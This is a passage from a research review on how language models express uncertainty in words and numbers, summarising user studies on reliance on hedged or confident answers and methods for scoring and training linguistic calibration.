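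Exaggeration also works only while people believe the figures. People trusted an adviser's predictions less after Li and colleagues revealed that it was overconfident. A company that overstated its model's confidence for its users' benefit would risk the same loss of trust.

### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers contained first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

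Small differences in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues recorded how often people chose to rely on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

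"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but their reliance rates differ by 32 points. Some of that difference may be chance, since the percentages all differ by multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between expressions of doubt and certainty is far too large to be chance. A developer who makes a model say "I'm pretty sure" whenever its confidence is 80% therefore cannot assume that readers will rely on it 80% of the time.

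The effect of a phrase also varies between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual English speakers, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. Using a method from *Rel-A.I* (2024), they showed participants a hard geography question and only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", then had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

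People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge often, so they may treat a hedge as a weaker sign of uncertainty.

Rathi and colleagues then estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying these rates by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are calculated, and no participant saw a wrong answer. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from MMLU. The calculation covers only strongly worded answers. GPT-4o used strong wording less often in Japanese than in English, which would reduce the difference in risk between the languages across all its answers.

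A high rate of reliance does not always mean overreliance. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were right 89% of the time, so people who relied on them 66% of the time may have been too cautious. Whether they were too cautious depends on how long it takes to look up an answer, and in this experiment choosing to look it up took no time.

### Highlights, scores and disclaimers

Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people benefit from seeing which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw only the answers. The others also saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words highlighted in red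 according to their token probabilities. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, which explains why accuracy did not rise. None of the differences in overall accuracy was statistically significant.

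When participants saw a score for each step, they agreed with the model as often as before but checked its answers less. They clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw only the answer, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But participants' judgements were no more accurate, so the diagram may only have made them think the answer had already been checked.

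The researchers did not select answers with accurate uncertainty scores, because they wanted to show people what current methods produce. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a poor format from that of poor scores. If the scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, no display format could have helped much.

Bo and colleagues compared highlighted words with a fixed disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information, and with leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the model's argument. Their 400 participants answered two hard questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong half the time. The last column is the average of the two rates before it.

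| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions if half the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 61% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject more wrong advice but also seemed to make them follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, raising it from 1.17 to 1.62.

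That result needs to be replicated. It is based on two questions, and it was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) in a study that made 36 such comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. A sentence attached to every answer also seems unlikely to help people tell right advice from wrong, unless it prompts them to think harder about the question. Bo and colleagues point out that users may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time.

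Features that help people rely on advice appropriately can also make a product less popular. Participants rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful when it came with highlights. In the puzzle experiment, people found confident advice more useful than hesitant advice, which fits the evidence that raters give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

### How advice changes people's own confidence

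People also need to know how far to trust their final answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer ten yes-or-no questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Participants could then revise their answers and probabilities, either without help, after seeing a language model's answer, or after seeing its answer and stated confidence. The main analysis covers 1,161 people.

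| What participants saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 65% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 3 points | 4 points |
| Model's answer | 63% | 69% | 67% | 78% | 4 points | 9 points |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62% | 70% | 69% | 85% | 6 points | 15 points |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Also showing them the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further, and it made them more overconfident.

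The confidence figures shown to participants were much too high. GPT-4o, for example, gave an average confidence of 94% on these questions but was right 68% of the time. The figures were still useful, since the three models were right on about 78% of answers given with more than 90% confidence and on only about 51% of the rest. Someone who knew this could have ignored the less confident answers, but participants had no way of knowing it, and a figure like 85% sounds high enough to trust.

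A calibrated display would have shown roughly 50% for those answers. The result is evidence that calibration matters to users even when a model's confidence already tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, although Sun and colleagues did not test a calibrated display.

Bo and colleagues also found that, on the law school questions, participants' confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had made the right decision. People who make a mistake while using a model may therefore have little sense that anything is wrong.

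Kapoor and colleagues also tested their trained confidence estimators, described earlier, in a user study. When participants saw confidence scores from a trained estimator, they agreed more often with the model's confident answers and less often with its unconfident ones. They did not do this when the scores were random. However, participants were about equally accurate whichever scores they saw, so adjusting their reliance did not visibly improve their results.

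### Evidence from real conversations

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their judgement, and they usually have to decide whether to accept an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied user behaviour in 98,007 real chatbot conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025. Users had shared some of these publicly, and the rest came from people who had agreed to have their chats collected.

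The analysis covers 368,644 cases in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. A language model classified the replies. In 29% of cases, users disputed the answer or questioned it, for example by asking for a source. In the other 71%, they carried on without visible objection.

Expressions of uncertainty made only a small difference to how users replied. After adjustment for topic, model, answer length and other factors, the odds of users checking an answer rather than accepting it were 10% higher when it expressed uncertainty, and the odds of them disputing it rather than accepting it were 4% higher. The cues in an answer barely helped to predict the user's reply, with an average AUROC of 0.55.

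These effects look much smaller than those in the experiments with phrases, but they were measured differently. The experimenters assigned the wording at random, whereas a chatbot may hedge more on questions where users already expect uncertainty. A hedge can also be easy to miss in a long answer, and many hedges in real answers may be routine phrases that users have learnt to ignore.

Biswas and Lin could not tell from the conversations whether users relied on the right answers. They had no record of whether each answer was correct, and a user who silently searched the web or gave up on the chatbot could count as having accepted its answer. Checking was often inconvenient, since only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, while perhaps a fifth appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

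### Which results recur

In nearly all the experiments, people respond to expressed confidence, whether it is a label, a percentage or a phrase, and they do so even when it is misleading. Methods that reduce overreliance also tend to reduce reliance on good advice, as happened with the underconfident adviser, the highlighted words in the law school test and the warnings about miscalibration.

Another pattern appears when the accuracy of the people, the adviser and the two together are set side by side.

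| Experiment | People alone | Adviser alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, four tasks | 64–73% | about 80% | 74–77% |
| Bo and colleagues, law school questions | 36% | 50% | 46% |
| Sun and colleagues, yes-or-no questions | 63% | about 70% | 69–70% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, medical questions | – | 50% | 62–66% |

In the first three rows, advice helped people but did not make them more accurate than the adviser. Steyvers and colleagues found the same with multiple-choice questions. Only the participants in the last row could search the web, and they did much better than the model. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that searching made the difference, but it suggests that people need an independent way to check an answer before a warning that it is doubtful can lead them to a better one.

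### Why the results differ

Participants' own knowledge explains some of the variation. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 9 points on questions where people's initial confidence was below average, but by only about 2 points where it was above average. Overconfidence also grew mainly on the questions where people had been unsure. People who cannot judge an answer have little to rely on except the model's confidence, which is probably why the labels had such a large effect on puzzles that most people could not solve.

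Difficulty also affects whether general caution helps. Suppose a warning makes people follow 10 percentage points less of all advice, right or wrong. If half the advice is right, the warning prevents as many mistakes as it causes. If 90% is right, the warning reduces the share of correct decisions by 8 points, because people reject nine pieces of good advice for each piece of bad advice. Several of these experiments made half the answers wrong, so they are likely to overstate the value of caution with a model that is usually right.

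The stakes could reverse that conclusion. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the same warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a drug dose. But none of these experiments varied the stakes. Bo and colleagues offered bonuses of at most 26 cents, and the people who answered medical questions were not making decisions about their own health. Researchers have largely not tested how people respond to a model's expressed uncertainty when they have much to lose.

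In experiments by Li and colleagues, feedback helped people recognise a miscalibrated adviser but did not help them make better use of its advice. A short practice phase may not be enough for people to learn how often an adviser's answers are correct when its stated confidence is 80%. Months of use might teach them more, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

The quality of the confidence signal probably matters at least as much as any of these factors. People benefited most on puzzles where the researchers had made confidence match correctness perfectly. Uncertainty estimates from real models did not significantly improve accuracy in the studies by Villavicencio, Sun and their colleagues. The experiments also differed in their questions and displays, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. A direct test would show everyone the same answers in the same format and vary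 only how well the confidence figures are calibrated and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

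## Automated scoring of expressed doubt, checked against human readers

Experiments with people are too slow for a developer to run on each of dozens of versions of a model, so researchers often score a model's expressions of doubt automatically. They convert each phrase, such as "probably", into a probability. They then measure linguistic calibration by comparing these probabilities with how often the answers are right, and faithfulness by comparing them with the model's internal confidence.

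### From phrases to probabilities

The simplest way to convert expressed doubt into a number is to look up the phrase in a table of averages from surveys that asked people what number each phrase suggests. To score model-written biographies, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave Anthropic's Claude 2 ten such averages from a 1990 study and let it estimate values for other phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined older surveys into a table of 115 phrases, averaging 336 human ratings per phrase.

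| Phrase | 1990 values | 2026 compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Likely | 0.75 | 0.655 |
| Toss-up | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a model says "likely" in 100 answers and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points under the 1990 values but by only 5.5 under the newer table. Both tables come from human ratings, so the choice of survey alone can account for most of a measured error.

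Faithfulness needs no answer key. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it for an answer with a single claim as

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone, as estimated by Google's Gemini Ultra. Internal confidence is a form of semantic confidence, the share of 20 further samples that do not contradict the answer. If a model writes "It was probably Thomas Jefferson", Gemini Ultra might rate its decisiveness at 0.75. If 9 of the 20 samples name someone else, internal confidence is 0.55 and faithfulness is 1 − (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.80. A plain "Thomas Jefferson", with a decisiveness of 1, would have a faithfulness of 0.55. A model that states a popular myth without hedging and repeats it in every sample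 would have a faithfulness of 1, even though its answer is wrong.

Yona and colleagues scored how well GPT and Gemini models' hedging matched their internal confidence on factual questions, giving each confidence level equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. The models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and the best score with a prompt asking them to hedge was 0.70. But a model that gave every answer a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.75, higher than any model they tested, so a high score would not prove that a model hedges more when it is less confident. Their plots of decisiveness against confidence are better evidence, and show only a weak correlation.

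*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models respond unevenly when asked to hedge if unsure. On SimpleQA, the request reduced the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's ECE stayed at 0.47, and its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

### Training with a simulated reader

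A long answer may contain many claims, some hedged and some not, so it has no single confidence to score. Band and colleagues call a text linguistically calibrated if people who have read it make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Those forecasts are probabilities, so they can be evaluated with a proper scoring rule.

They started from the base model Llama 2 7B. For each topic, they sampled eight paragraphs and had Claude 2 merge them into one that expressed doubt in proportion to how much the eight disagreed. If six of the eight named the same book, the merged paragraph might give that book a 75% chance. They trained the model on these merged paragraphs and then applied reinforcement learning. A simulated reader, made of two small language models, listed the possible answers in a paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the log of the probability assigned to the right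 answer.

In one example, the trained model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance of being the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel. If a reader adopts that figure, the model's reward is log 0.75, or −0.29. If the paragraph leaves the reader certain of the wrong book, the reward is about −9.2, the lowest value the training allowed.

Paid readers then judged about 1,000 paragraphs from each of three versions of the model. The last column shows the result with Claude 2 as the reader, on a larger set of trivia questions.

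| Training | Accuracy (human readers) | ECE, human readers | ECE, Claude 2 as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for factual accuracy only | 60% | 0.404 | 0.367 |
| Merged paragraphs | 57% | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Merged paragraphs, then reward for the reader's forecasts | 60% | 0.116 | 0.108 |

Human readers' judgements matched Claude's closely partly because of how Band and colleagues selected and instructed the readers. They told readers to ignore what they already knew and to take the text literally. From 117 candidates, they kept the 15 whose test answers best matched the expected ones, and later removed five whose judgements no longer agreed well with Claude's. The first version's ECE of 0.404 is simply its error rate, because readers treated its unhedged text as 100% certain. Ordinary users may be more sceptical of plain statements and less attentive to figures. The experiment shows that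 careful, literal readers can recover the probabilities in a text, which is necessary but not sufficient for users to be calibrated.

The benefit also shrank on unfamiliar material. With the simulated reader, the final version had an ECE of 0.34 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.62 for the version rewarded only for accuracy.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a speaker model using a listener model's decisions to accept or reject its answers. The speaker wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener received each reply with the answer blanked out, so it had to judge by tone, detail and hedging. The researchers then used DPO to train the speaker, ranking accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers highest, rejected right answers next, and accepted wrong answers last.

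Five human annotators played a trivia game in which the model's replies supposedly came from a teammate. Once questions whose answers the annotators knew were excluded, 79 replies remained from the original Mistral 7B and 78 from the trained version.

| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

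People accepted far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which most of the displays and disclaimers in the previous section did not achieve. The sample is small, though, and better hedging may not explain all of the improvement, because readers can easily reject a reply that contains no answer. In the automated test, the trained model declined to answer about 25% of questions, up from less than 1%.

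The simulated listener also exaggerated how much the method reduced acceptance of right answers. The share accepted fell from 76% to 55% with the simulated listener, but only from 84% to 81% with people. A developer who relied on the simulation alone might have abandoned a useful method.

Two later methods use confidence estimates instead of a listener's verdicts. Tao and colleagues measured how closely Qwen3-8B's sampled answers agreed in meaning, then fine-tuned the model on sentences that expressed the corresponding level of doubt. On Natural Questions, the ECE of its wording fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

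Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. They represent a phrase by a spread of readings because people may assign different probabilities to a word such as "probably". Suppose an answer sounds 85% confident but past answers like it were right only 60% of the time. The method searches a list for hedges with an average reading near 60% and a similar spread, and a language model works them into the answer. Yeh and colleagues report reductions in calibration error of up to 58% on question sets like those used to fit the correction. Language models supplied the readings in the list, so the benefit to users depends on whether people read the phrases as those models do.

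### Do models and people mean the same thing?

The largest set of human ratings for whole hedged sentences comes from Tao and colleagues. They had four leading models answer factual questions with different degrees of doubt, then collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 sentences. They used the ratings to test several automatic methods for converting sentences to scores. The root-mean-square error was about 17 points for GPT-5 with a decisiveness prompt like the one Yona and colleagues introduced, 14 points for GPT-5 with a simpler prompt, and 7 points for a small model trained on human ratings.

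Those errors are measured against filtered human ratings. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings that fell too far from the average for the intended level of doubt, which left 12,762 of the 50,000, and kept only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as 100% for a refusal to answer. But the filter also removed sincere ratings from people who read a phrase in an unusual way, so the converters would probably do worse at predicting an individual reader's rating.

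Duan and colleagues compare their human table with values fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, and the differences look dramatic.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The human column shows how people interpret a phrase, while the GPT-4o column was fitted to whether the model's answers were right when it used the phrase. GPT-4o could interpret "very likely" exactly as people do and still use it for wrong answers. The published GPT-4o values are also all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are positions in a ranking of 32 phrases rather than probabilities. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that GPT-4o is right 36% of the time when it uses "very likely".

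The result on discrimination is more solid. When Duan and colleagues used the human table to score GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics, AUROC was 0.41, so people who read the phrases in the usual way would have trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Replacing the table's values with fitted ones raised AUROC to about 0.6. This helps software that uses the fitted values, but a user who sees "very likely" still thinks of 85%.

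Refitting the table also assumes that a model uses each phrase consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this assumption with 13 models and 11 question sets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. These averages predicted internal confidence on new questions from the same set with a typical error of 8 to 16 points. When the averages came from a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points.

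The order of most models' phrases seemed similar from task to task in large part because plain, unhedged sentences were counted as one of the phrases. Without them, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The remaining phrases were also close together in confidence. A separate dictionary for each model would therefore need refitting for each kind of question, and even then "probably" and "possibly" might differ little.

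### Human habits or plain numbers

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express doubt the way people do. Their reason is that users, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out, tend to interpret a model's sentences as they would a person's, and so assume that a confident tone is justified. People also combine hedges to express finer degrees of doubt, whereas models usually use one at a time, according to Duan and colleagues.

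But human habits are an imperfect standard. People hedge to be polite as well as to express doubt, and they are often overconfident. Conventions also differ between languages, as the experiment with Japanese speakers showed. A model could imitate these habits convincingly, yet its wording might not indicate how likely its answer is to be right.

Scoring a stated number such as 70% requires no conversion table. The model also doesn't have to choose a phrase that matches a probability, which models find difficult. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but they did not reliably match stronger phrases to higher probabilities. Giving them the most likely value directly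 did not solve the problem. The score also penalised models that never used some of the phrases, so part of the shortfall may reflect a narrow vocabulary.

Numbers have their own difficulties. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with figures often misinterpret them, and the chatbot users interviewed about "85%" disagreed over what it was a percentage of. Models also don't always express confidence better in numbers than in words. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.82 for its hedges when it was asked to hedge. GPT-5 did better with percentages, at 0.72 compared with 0.53 for hedges. The better format depends on the model, and a reply could use both, as in "probably, about 70%", where the number gives the word a definite meaning.

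### What an automated reader misses

Automated readers are most dependable when a text contains no hedges or states its confidence in figures. In the experiment by Band and colleagues, Claude's confidence readings correlated with people's at 0.99 for the unhedged paragraphs and 0.63 for the final, hedged version, although a small check found that one person's readings correlated with another's at 0.89. An automated score can therefore show that a model never expresses doubt, or that training has cut its error from 0.40 to 0.12, but a difference of a few points between two models that both hedge is within the automated readers' margin of error.

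Averages also hide disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Suppose half of readers take the phrase to mean 30% and the other half 70%, and the model uses it for answers that are right 50% of the time. The average reading is 50%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated under automated scoring, even though every reader is off by 20 points. To detect this, researchers would need ratings from many people and would have to keep the unusual ones.

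Real readers also have prior knowledge, which both simulated-reader studies deliberately excluded. Someone who half remembers the right answer may ignore a hedge or distrust a confident tone, and researchers cannot predict which from the wording alone.

People may also dislike a style that an automated listener rewards. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model trained with LACIE answered December, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." The training encouraged correct answers that sound certain, as this one does. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find such replies off-putting, which the listener could not detect.
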